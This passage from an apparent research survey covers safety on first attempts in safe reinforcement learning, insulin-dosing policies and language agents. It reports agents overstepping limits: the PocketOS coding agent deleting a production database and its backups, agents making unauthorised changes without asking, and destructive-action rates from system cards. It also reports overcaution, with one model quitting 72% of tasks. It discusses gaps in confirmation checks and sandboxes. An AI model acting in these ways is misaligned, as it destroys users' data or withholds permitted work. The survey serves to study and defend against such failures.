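The training histories come from a teacher that first searches for the hidden task and then switches to an expert policy. The teacher explores more when more of its budget remains. On the running robots, it finds the hidden speed limit by speeding up every 25 steps until it incurs a cost. A network that imitates this teacher therefore learns to cross the limit too, so it incurs some cost in the first episode by design.

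The teacher is supposed to stop searching when its budget runs low, but it sometimes exceeds it. With the better of two experts, this happened in 5% of episodes on the grid and in 7% to 13% elsewhere. With the weaker expert, the rate reached 33% for the car. The main models learned to imitate an equal number of histories from each expert, so their training data included many violations.

#### How the penalty changes

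A-Lag predicts the immediate cost of each action and makes costly actions less likely. If the original policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the predicted cost is $\hat c(a)$, the new probability is proportional to

$$\pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda_k \hat c(a)},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the penalty in episode $k$. After each episode, the strength changes according to

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_{c,k} - d}{d_{\max}},$$

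where $G_{c,k}$ is the cost of the episode, $d$ is the budget, $d_{\max}$ is the largest budget used in that environment and $\eta$ is a step size. The strength can't go below zero or above a fixed maximum.

On the grid, $\eta$ is 1 and $d_{\max}$ is 15. If the budget is 5 and the first episode has a cost of 11, the strength rises from 0 to 6/15 = 0.4. Suppose the policy would otherwise choose equally often between two actions with predicted costs of 0 and 2. In the second episode, it chooses the action with a predicted cost of 2 about 31% of the time. If the second episode has a cost of 2, the strength falls to 0.2.

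A-Lag's penalty always starts at zero, so in the first episode A-Lag behaves exactly like its underlying network and is no safer.

#### What happened after the first episode

A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost both fell after the first episode in all five environments. Kwon and colleagues show this only as curves, with no table of first-episode values, and the published averages don't determine those values. On the grid, for example, A-Lag broke its budget in 18.0% of all episodes. Its first-episode rate could have been 18%, or it could have been 100% if the other 49 episodes averaged 16.3%.

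Violations can also be a problem after the first episode. On the four-legged robot, the violation rate of ordinary safe algorithm distillation fell in the second episode and then rose again, while A-Lag's stayed low.

The team also ran A-Lag with its penalty held at zero. The adaptive penalty reduced the average violation rate in every environment, for example from 20.9% to 18.0% on the grid and from 20.1% to 16.4% for the car. Both versions use the same network and have no penalty in the first episode, so this improvement must come from later episodes.

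A fixed penalty would act from the first step. Kwon and colleagues also tested one, choosing its strength on training tasks. On the four-legged robot, the violation rate was 17.4% with the fixed penalty and 18.4% with the adaptive one. The adaptive penalty did better in three of the other environments, and there was no difference in the fourth. But these rates are averages over whole deployments, so a fixed penalty could still be the better choice for the first episode.

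More varied training data may also help. When the teacher's histories covered many different budgets, A-Lag's violation rate on the grid was 9.7 percentage points lower than when they all used the largest budget. The difference in cost appeared early in the deployments. Part of this effect probably arises because the version trained only on the largest budget was tested with smaller ones. In the other environments, the effect on cost was mixed.

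### Fewer violations or smaller ones?

The table compares A-Lag with ordinary safe algorithm distillation over all episodes.

| Environment | Violation rate, ordinary | Violation rate, A-Lag | Excess cost, ordinary | Excess cost, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 22.9% | 18.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Point robot | 13.9% | 13.7% | 4.20 | 3.88 |
| Car | 20.7% | 16.4% | 5.84 | 3.99 |
| Two-legged robot | 12.3% | 15.8% | 2.46 | 1.99 |
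| Four-legged robot | 35.6% | 18.4% | 2.17 | 2.23 |

On the four-legged robot, A-Lag broke the limit half as often as the ordinary method but exceeded it by the same amount overall. Its overruns averaged about 12, compared with 6 for the ordinary method. If an overrun of 10 is enough to damage the robot, A-Lag may be the more dangerous of the two despite its lower violation rate.

The penalty contributed to this. Adding it to the same network reduced the violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can't account for a low-cost action now leading to a high-cost situation later.

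The opposite happened on the two-legged robot, where A-Lag broke its budget more often despite a slightly lower mean cost (3.59 compared with 3.70). Its overruns were smaller, averaging about 13 compared with 20.

Methods that break fewer limits can also earn less reward. A third method in the study had the lowest violation rate on the grid, at 10.8%, but it almost never found the goal. A-Lag's safety gains came with lower reward than the ordinary method's in the last three episodes everywhere except on the two-legged robot. The drop was largest on the four-legged robot, at about 18%.

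Chance differences between trained networks also affect the comparison. On the four-legged robot, the two methods' violation rates differed by 17.2 percentage points, and they still differed by 14.6 points with A-Lag's penalty switched off. Without the penalty, both networks learn to choose actions in the same way, so the 14.6-point gap may come from variation in training. On the point robot, A-Lag's mean cost was lower than the ordinary method's with two training seeds and higher with the third. In tests with different mixes of strong and weak experts in the training data, A-Lag had the lower violation rate in only 16 of 25 cases.

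### Patients the system has never seen

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon and colleagues test policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. The policies don't adapt to a new patient, so an entire test can be seen as a different kind of first attempt.

The team tested eight safe learning algorithms on three treatment tasks: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one. For each task, they trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, using one-day episodes with one simulated patient per age group. They then tested each policy for seven days on nine other patients in the same age group, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently in ways the policy couldn't observe directly. The results are averages over three seeds.

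The main measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The researchers also calculated a risk index, which gives more weight to dangerous highs and lows. They wanted more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but all seven missed both on new patients.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, new patients |
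|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |

The drop of 8 to 13 percentage points adds roughly 14 to 21 hours outside the range each week. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept even its training patients in range only 37% of the time, so transfer didn't cause its failure.

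A shield that predicts each patient's glucose recovered much of the loss. For type 2 patients with a pump, it raised time in range by 14.2 percentage points with PPO-Lag and 13.5 with CPO. It did little for PCPO, because it can only adjust the underlying policy's actions.

A simpler shield with fixed rules often made things worse. For type 1 patients under CPO, it reduced the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8% but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%. The predictive shield reduced both, to 5.5% and 0.2%.

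However, the predictive shield needs some of the patient's history before it can make predictions. Until then it relies on fixed rules of its own, so it offers less protection at the start. The study doesn't report results for the first hours or the first day separately, or a violation rate per episode. An average over patients can also hide one who does very badly. A mean time in range of 76.7% could come from nine patients at 76.7% each, or from eight at 80% and one at 50%.

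### How many clean first attempts are enough?

Even a perfect record on first attempts may say little if it's short. If the true chance of failure is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. The bound is almost 10% after 30 clean first attempts, like the drone's, and falls to 1% after about 300. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives bounds of 13.9% for 20 trials and 5.8% for 50. A single failure in 30 attempts raises the bound to about 15%.

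Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without deaths or complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of such reports should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. The same question applies to a robot whose sensors record collisions but not scratches.

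#### Count tasks, not episodes

Suppose researchers test a system on 30 new tasks for 50 episodes each and see no violations. Only 30 of the 1,500 episodes were first attempts, so the upper bound on the violation rate for a first attempt is about 10%. Pooling all the episodes would give a bound of 0.2%, but 1,470 of them came after the system had some experience of the task.

Starting again with an empty history gives more first episodes, but they aren't independent if they are on the same task. If an obstacle right in front of the robot causes a failure, it will probably do so every time. With $m$ tasks and $r$ fresh starts on each, a standard approximation for the effective number of attempts is

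$$\frac{mr}{1+(r-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same task. For 30 tasks with 15 starts each, this gives 450 if $\rho = 0$, about 56 if $\rho = 0.5$ and only 30 if $\rho = 1$.

The shaded bands on the curves treat deployments as the unit, so they may understate the uncertainty about new tasks. The team also ran a stricter analysis that resampled whole test tasks. In that analysis, A-Lag's mean cost was clearly lower than the ordinary method's on the grid, the car and the four-legged robot, but not on the other two.

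The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. *RoboLab* (2026) notes that ten episodes on one task leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 for conclusions about a single task. More repeats help with claims about that task, but a claim about new tasks needs more tasks. Jobs that follow one another without a reset may not be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, recommends treating the whole run as the unit or allowing for the dependence, because each job depends on the state left by earlier ones.

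The bound also assumes that the test tasks resemble the ones the system will face later. If the system broke no limits in 300 first episodes on dry floors, we would still know very little about how often it would break them on oily floors.

### What a usable report should contain

A report on first attempts should give:

- the violation rate and excess cost for episode 1 alone, broken down by budget, since budgets near zero are the hardest to meet;
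- the reward in the same episodes, because a system that does nothing can look very safe;
- the number of new tasks, how the researchers chose them and how they differ from the training tasks;
- the number of fresh starts per task and the results for each training seed, with an uncertainty range that treats the task as the unit;
- any data collected on the new task before episode 1, for example to adapt a safety critic, along with any harm done while collecting them.

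For example, researchers could test a system once on each of 300 new tasks and find that it exceeds its budget on six of them, by an average of 10. The violation rate is then 2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, and the excess cost, averaged over all 300 tasks, is 0.2. A test of this size should often be practical in simulation, since new layouts are easy to generate and Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark trains systems up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks. On real machines, testing 300 new tasks may be impractical, and with fewer tasks the range will often be wide.

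## How do language agents act in an environment they do not know?

A language agent has learned about email, databases and online shops from huge amounts of text, so it doesn't need to delete a file to find out what deletion does. A robot adapting to a new task may know little about it, but in most experiments so far the robot receives a numerical signal when it does harm. A language agent usually gets no such signal. If it forwards the wrong email, the mail program still reports success. It may also have only one attempt, because a live inbox doesn't reset.

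An agent's broad knowledge can prevent many bad first attempts. It can also lead the agent to make plausible guesses about details that differ between inboxes, and agents often act on such guesses when they could have checked.

### Acting before looking

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents find out when they have no task. Models were placed in three text-based simulators (a household, a science world and a crafting game) and told to gather useful information within 100 steps. Each environment had a list of checkpoints, which are facts a competent explorer should discover, such as reachable rooms, important objects and hidden constraints. Coverage is the share of these checkpoints that the agent finds.

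Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had an average coverage of 28.5%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks, its coverage fell to 18.8%. Such training gives an agent no reason to look around once it has found a route that works. Two larger models, both since replaced by newer ones, did better. GPT-4.1 reached 49.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5%, so poor exploration is not a fixed property of language agents.

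Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, found a similar narrowing on puzzles that looked unlike the models' earlier training data. In a box-pushing game, training raised a small model's success rate on a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. When the model was first taught to describe the current state and predict the next one, it reached 59.8% on a single attempt and 69.5% in eight after the same training.

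Ye and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent explore for a fixed number of steps before it receives a task. The agent writes a summary of what it found, then receives the task with the summary in its prompt. The benefit depends on the quality of the exploration. When Qwen3-4B carried out the tasks, a summary of Claude Opus 4.5's exploration raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while a summary of its own exploration lowered it by 2.2 points.

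The team then trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of five task runs to one exploration run, with coverage as the reward for exploring. Its average success rate was 77.2% without a separate exploration phase and 79.5% with one. Training on tasks alone gave 73.9% without the phase and 73.5% with it. These figures measure task success, and exploring a simulated kitchen uses up steps but does no harm. In a real account, an agent exploring freely could delete data by trying out a button.

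JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested models up to GPT-5 on search games with a limited number of queries. In one game, the model had to find the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak among several low ones. With 48 queries, GPT-5 reached 72% of the maximum height on average, while a program of a few lines reached 97%. Models often settled near an early good result and spent most of their remaining queries there. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and several newer generations of models have followed, so its scores probably understate what current models can do.

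Splitting the queries among independent runs and keeping the best result often helped. In a game about searching a tree, four runs of 12 queries each raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.94. But this only works when somebody can discard the bad runs, which isn't possible if, for example, those runs made mistaken bank transfers.

Exploring too little is dangerous when the agent commits early to something it can't undo. It isn't necessarily unsafe otherwise, since an agent that does almost nothing also explores very little. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini in a simulation of nine everyday apps. In 11 of them, the agent changed something without first collecting the information it needed, and in another 10 it had seen the information but didn't use it. In one example, the user asked the agent to remove a payment card from every app, but it deleted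 the card from one and never checked the others.

### Looking and changing

Most software lets an agent look at something without changing it. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this distinction between looking and changing to study which steps cause failures. Their main tests simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. For example, looking up a reservation is a looking step, and cancelling it is a changing step. For each run, they measured how far the numbers of looking and changing steps each differed from those in a successful reference run. They then used logistic regression to relate these differences to the odds of success.

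For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing changing step multiplied the odds of success by 0.04, while each extra or missing looking step multiplied them by 0.81. If the chance of success starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1), a difference of one changing step reduces the odds to 0.16 and the chance to about 14%. A difference of one looking step reduces the chance only to about 76%. Across three models and both settings, a difference of one changing step cut the odds by 55% to 96%, compared with 1% to 19% for one looking step.

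The design of the tasks probably explains part of this result, since a wrong cancellation spoils the final state of a booking and a redundant search doesn't. Still, only 14% to 18% of steps changed anything, so checking only those steps would let the agent act freely most of the time.

In Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard, when the agent proposes a change, a second model describes it in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. The safeguard also reminds the agent of the relevant rules before a change and removes old, irrelevant parts of the conversation. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, the success rate rose from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking, from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 78.9% to 82.0% for GPT-5. On the shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell slightly.

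The user in these tests was another language model, whose replies presumably did not become less careful as the requests added up. A real person who has to approve one step in six may stop reading the requests. The check may also have a gap, because the agent's next action after the user replies runs without being checked. If the user rejects a change and the agent replaces it with another bad one, the second change could apparently go through.

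Jiang, Qian and colleagues add a second agent that pauses the first before each change. The second agent looks up any missing facts in the environment with read-only requests and blocks the change if it conflicts with the facts. With this check, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 63.7% to 78.0% on ordinary tasks and from 42.0% to 62.6% on harder ones.

In the same study, simply telling the agent to survey the environment at the start slightly lowered success on the ordinary tasks, to 61.9%. Jiang, Qian and colleagues explain that an early survey happens before the agent knows what it will change, and the useful facts can be buried by the time it acts. Ye and colleagues found that early exploration helped, but only with models that explored well. For a live task, checking just before each change seems better, because it also catches anything that has changed since the survey.

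Both safeguards depend on a correct list of the actions that change something. If a tool's description leaves out a side effect, a harmful action can be mistaken for a harmless one. Actions meant only to read information can also do damage. Opening a link can confirm a subscription, a heavy query can slow down a live database, and a private file can end up in a log.

### Stopping to ask

An agent can't learn some facts by inspecting its environment. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, and the inbox contains two messages from Alice with that subject. The agent may not be able to tell which one the user meant, even after reading both. The two-world argument applies here too, except that the user knows the answer and the agent can ask.

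*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The system instructions told the models to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous, but they changed something without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. Across all tasks, 15.2% of runs included a change that the user hadn't authorised. This rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, even though the two models' success rates differed by only about five points.

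The models handled ambiguity much worse when records were linked. They acted without asking in 76.1% of runs when the ambiguous item belonged to something like an email thread or a recurring meeting, but in 10.6% when it stood alone.

Each model attempted each task once, so 15.2% is a violation rate for first attempts. It is a limited measure of safety in an unfamiliar environment because the models received the full starting state in their prompts and didn't have to find anything out. The test also counts breaches of permission, not damage, so an unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects outside the workspace.

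An agent can also have all the facts and still not combine them. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on hazards that become apparent only when information from several screens is combined. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, no general-purpose model took the harmful action in more than 22.0% of cases, and one did so in only 1.1%. The screens were the same as in the tests without that sentence, so these models could evidently identify the action as harmful once the hazard was described. The sentence had little effect on two models built specifically for computer use, which took the harmful action in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases.

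Proprietary models in the same study did much less harm, but caution made some of them less useful. Three of the five completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions of the tasks.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, measured this tradeoff for agents that can quit. They tested 12 models on 144 risky scenarios with vague instructions, using one language model both to imitate the tools and to score safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling agents they could quit raised safety by only 0.17 on average. Telling them they must quit in certain situations, such as when they needed more information to act safely, raised safety by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

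In one scenario, the agent's task was to send all of the user's Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. An agent with permission to quit noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address. With the stricter instruction, the agent stopped and asked.

The loss of helpfulness was small partly because of the scoring. An agent could get 2 of the 3 points for helpfulness by quitting to ask in a risky, ambiguous situation, and the scenarios were designed to produce such situations. Claude Sonnet 4 improved the most in safety, from 1.02 to 2.23, but it quit 72% of the tasks, which would make it nearly useless in everyday office work.

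The instruction also did little for some open models. Llama 3.1 8B quit less than 1% of the tasks, and its safety score fell slightly. Training doesn't always solve this problem. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained agents learned to ask when a contact's name was ambiguous. These agents often don't ask in unfamiliar states, but the mentor theorem discussed earlier relies on a system that does so reliably.

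### A database deleted in nine seconds

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, described a bad first attempt that nothing stopped. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups with a single request to the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person to notice and intervene.

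An AI coding agent running Claude deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent was doing a routine task but had access to the live system instead of being confined to a test environment. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and stopped some customers' operations almost completely, although the company eventually recovered the data.

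When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The model could therefore recognise the violations afterwards, but it may not have considered the rules before it acted, since a language model can produce such an explanation from the record of what happened.

### Making a first attempt recoverable

A sandbox is a separate copy of a system where an agent can make its first attempt without damaging the real one. Someone can then inspect the result before running the same steps on the real system. For a database, this could mean making the changes on a copy and counting the rows that disappear. If the user wanted to remove 12 old records and the trial run removes 40,000, the count shows the mistake before any real data is lost.

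But a sandbox, like a robot simulator, may differ from the real system in a way that matters. A copied database may contain only one customer called Smith when the real one has 30. The agent must also have no way to reach the real system from the sandbox, such as a password in a file.

Staged permissions limit what the agent can do until there is evidence that it can be trusted with more. It might start with read-only access, then be allowed to write drafts, and later to make reversible changes. Permanent deletions and payments could require approval every time. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes two tools that limit an agent's actions. Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

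Undo is the most convenient protection, because the agent can work at full speed and somebody can repair the damage later. How well it works depends on the action:

| Action | A way to make it recoverable | What may still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a shared document | Keep earlier versions | Somebody may already have acted on the wrong text |
| Delete a database | Keep backups that the agent can't delete | Changes since the last backup, and time offline |
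| Send an email | Hold it for a few minutes before sending | Everything, once the recipient has read it |
| Send cryptocurrency | Ask the user to confirm the address | The whole amount, if the address is wrong |

The PocketOS backups didn't protect the data because the request that deleted the database could delete them too. An undo function is only useful if the same mistake can't destroy it. Somebody also has to notice the mistake in time, which is less likely when every tool reports success. Even a full recovery of the data doesn't undo the 30 hours a rental company lost.

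### How often do current models do this?

Some developers now cover destructive actions in their system cards, the reports they publish about a model's tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of destructive actions on production systems, the failure rate was 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS incident) and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

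That is a large improvement over a few model generations. Even so, an agent with a failure rate of 0.8% would have about a 55% chance of failing at least once if it faced 100 independent situations like those in the test. Ordinary work presumably contains fewer such situations than a test designed to provoke them.

Later system cards suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reproduced in *claude fable 5*, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes such actions in pursuit of a user's goals. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties", a much broader statement that does not show how often the model takes destructive actions.

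### Learning from a failed attempt

If an agent can try a task more than once, it can learn from what went wrong. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this with a method called LaMer. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what happened and a plan for the next attempt. It then starts again from the same initial state, with its parameters unchanged and the earlier attempts and reflections in its prompt.

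During training, the agent tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3\right],$$

where $R_k$ is the reward from attempt $k$ and $\gamma$ is usually 0.6. If we ignore discounting within an attempt, a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. Failing at first can therefore be worthwhile if it reveals enough to make a later success more likely.

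The table shows how many tasks each method solved within one, two and three attempts. The baseline is GiGPO, the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method in the study.

| Task | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box pushing) | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban (box pushing) | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
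| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

LaMer was clearly better after three attempts, but its first attempt was worse on two of the three tasks. The training objective allows this trade-off. On Minesweeper, where LaMer started worse, applying the formula to the table's results gives about 0.60 for LaMer and about 0.54 for GiGPO.

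Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does. If the agent stops as soon as it succeeds, LaMer would average about 1.15 failed attempts per Minesweeper task and GiGPO about 1.38, so LaMer would do less damage overall if every failure were equally harmful. But LaMer would fail on the first attempt 56% of the time, compared with 48% for GiGPO. If that first failure deleted a database that had no backup, the agent would have no second attempt in which to use what it had learned.

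None of the studies cited here reports harm by attempt number. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues measured success on each attempt but not harm, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* counted unauthorised changes but gave each model only one attempt at each task. A reflective agent may well be safer on its second attempt, but a higher success rate isn't enough to show this, because an agent can complete a task and still make unauthorised changes, as happened in 12.8% of the successful runs in the office tasks.

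## Do safety rules carry over to tasks a language agent has not seen?

A language agent that can complete an unfamiliar task may still do it unsafely. The cause could be a fault in how developers train agents, or safe behaviour could be harder to carry from one task to another than skill is. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that training isn't the whole explanation.

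In their setting, an agent observes its environment, reads a description of its task and chooses an action. The task determines the reward. Safety means either staying out of a set of banned states or performing well despite disturbances. The agent learns by copying a teacher on some tasks. The researchers then measure the imitation error, which is how much the agent's actions differ from the teacher's on unseen tasks. They run each experiment once with a teacher that respects safety and once with a teacher that ignores it, and compare how much the error grows.

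Suppose a drone has to fly to a target. A teacher that ignores safety flies straight to it, so moving the target slightly changes the course slightly. A safe teacher must go around a forbidden zone, and moving the target slightly may switch the best route from the left of the zone to the right. A student that blends the two routes for a target in between would fly into the zone.

### Why safe control is more sensitive to the task

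Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple control problem, in which the state changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t.$$

$x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the control action and $w_t$ is a disturbance. The reward at each step is $-x_t^\top Q x_t - u_t^\top R u_t$, so the system should stay near zero with small control actions. The matrix $Q$ defines the task by setting which departures from zero are penalized most.

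For each $Q$, the best controller is a matrix $K(Q)$ that turns the state into an action. $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$ is best when the disturbances are random, and $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$ is best when they are as harmful as a fixed limit allows. The Lipschitz constant of each mapping from $Q$ to $K$ is the most that the controller can change per unit of change in $Q$. If an unseen task is 0.1 away from the nearest training task, reusing that task's controller gives an error of at most 0.2 when the constant is 2, but the error could be as large as 2 when the constant is 20.

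The theorem compares the two constants:

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\ \text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

Double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how well the extremes of $A$, $B$ and $R$ line up. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\|B\| = 0.5$ and $\|R^{-1}\| = 1$, the safe controller is at least 4.9 times as sensitive to the task when $\|A\| = 0.05$. The ratio is large when $\|A\|$ is small because the system settles by itself, so the ordinary controller does little whatever the task is.

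At $\|A\| = 0.35$, however, the formula gives 0.69, which doesn't guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive. With these values the theorem also requires $\|A\|$ to be below about 0.36, so the state must shrink by almost two thirds at every step even without control. Few safety-critical systems do this. Slutzky and colleagues therefore estimated the ratio for random systems that don't meet the theorem's conditions, and it was consistently above 1. A higher constant only suggests that a mapping is harder to learn from examples, so they tested that separately.

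### Errors on unseen control tasks

In the table, an error of 100 means the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's is 1% of the squared size of the teacher's action. The errors on training tasks come from states or flights the student hadn't seen.

| Setting | Teacher | Error, training tasks | Error, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Withstands disturbances | 2.2 | 4,018 |
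| Linear control | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |

The linear experiment used 1,000 tasks, with 800 for training. Another version used 80,000 tasks, with 64,000 for training, and had the student copy the controller matrix directly. In that version, the student's error on unseen tasks was 1,266 with the safe teacher and 14 with the other teacher. The safe teacher's student fitted its training tasks better, with an error of 1.2 compared with 13.2, so a failure to learn those tasks can't explain its higher error on unseen ones.

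The simulated quadcopter had to reach targets on a grid, with 30 targets for training and 10 for testing. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and the other had practised against an adversary that could push the quadcopter with a force of up to 20% of its weight. On unseen targets, the students of these two teachers had about six to eight times the error of a third student, which learned from neither of them. The error measures how much a student's actions differed from its teacher's, not how many cubes the student hit, so a student with a large error could still have missed every cube.

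### A small model in a customer database

The language-agent test used a text-based simulation of a browser for managing customer records. The student was a version of LLaMA 3.2 with about 1 billion parameters, and the teacher was GPT-5.2. There were 30 tasks, such as creating an account with a given name and email address. The team trained the student on 24 of them and tested it on the other six. Each task had nine runs with different details, some of them deliberately invalid.

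The safe teacher had seven rules in its prompt. For example, it had to tell the user before saving personal information, and warn the user immediately before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. The other teacher had no safety rules. The student never saw the rules, so it had to infer them from what the teacher did.

Averaged over eight random seeds, the imitation error of the student with the safe teacher rose from 16.5% on new runs of the training tasks to 25.9% on unseen tasks. With the other teacher, it rose only from 15.8% to 16.9%. The two students had similar error rates on the training tasks, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference.

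Imitation error is a poor measure of harm, though. Here it is the share of actions that don't match the teacher's character for character, so leaving out a warning about a fake email address counts the same as giving a good warning in different words. The safe teacher writes messages to the user, which a student can phrase in many ways, while most of the other work is clicking buttons and copying values into fields. The safe teacher's runs contained 324 more actions than the other teacher's, about 12% of the safe teacher's total. If most of those were warnings, differences in wording alone could account for much of the 9.5-point rise.

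The test could also miss harm. The student predicts each action from a page and history that the teacher produced, so the test doesn't show what happens after the student makes its own mistake. Slutzky and colleagues had automatic checks for whether a run followed each rule, and the share of unseen tasks on which the student broke a rule would be much easier to interpret than its rate of exact matches.

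The student was also tiny by current standards, and the team trained only a small set of added parameters. A larger model might have learned the purpose of the warnings from the same examples. The experiment is therefore good evidence that copying safe actions can fail to transfer in a small model, but weak evidence about the agents that companies now deploy, which usually receive their rules in writing, as the teacher did.

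### One written rule, many tasks

If a safety rule is written down, the agent doesn't have to work it out from examples, only recognise when it applies in a new task. For example, "Warn the user before entering a phone number without ten digits" applies both to adding a new customer and to changing an address, although the clicks differ. Shields also separate safety from the task, but unlike written rules, they need a formal model of the environment.

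*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested how well such rules carry over to new tasks. Each rule names a tool that triggers it, describes an incident in ordinary language, and explains how to limit and repair the damage. After each use of that tool, the agent checks whether the incident has happened. Under one rule, for example, the agent checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected directory and, if so, deletes the copy.

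Researchers wrote 25 rules for 750 risky coding tasks, one for each kind of risk. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, caused incidents in 567 of the tasks, and the rules detected 542 of these incidents, or about 96%. Simulated household tasks were more varied, so each kind of hazard needed two to five rules. These rules detected all 143 incidents.

Xiao and colleagues tested the household rules on 50 harmless tasks that closely resembled the dangerous ones, because a rule that blocks everything would also detect every incident. For example, they replaced putting a fork in the microwave with putting a potato in it. There were no false alarms, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

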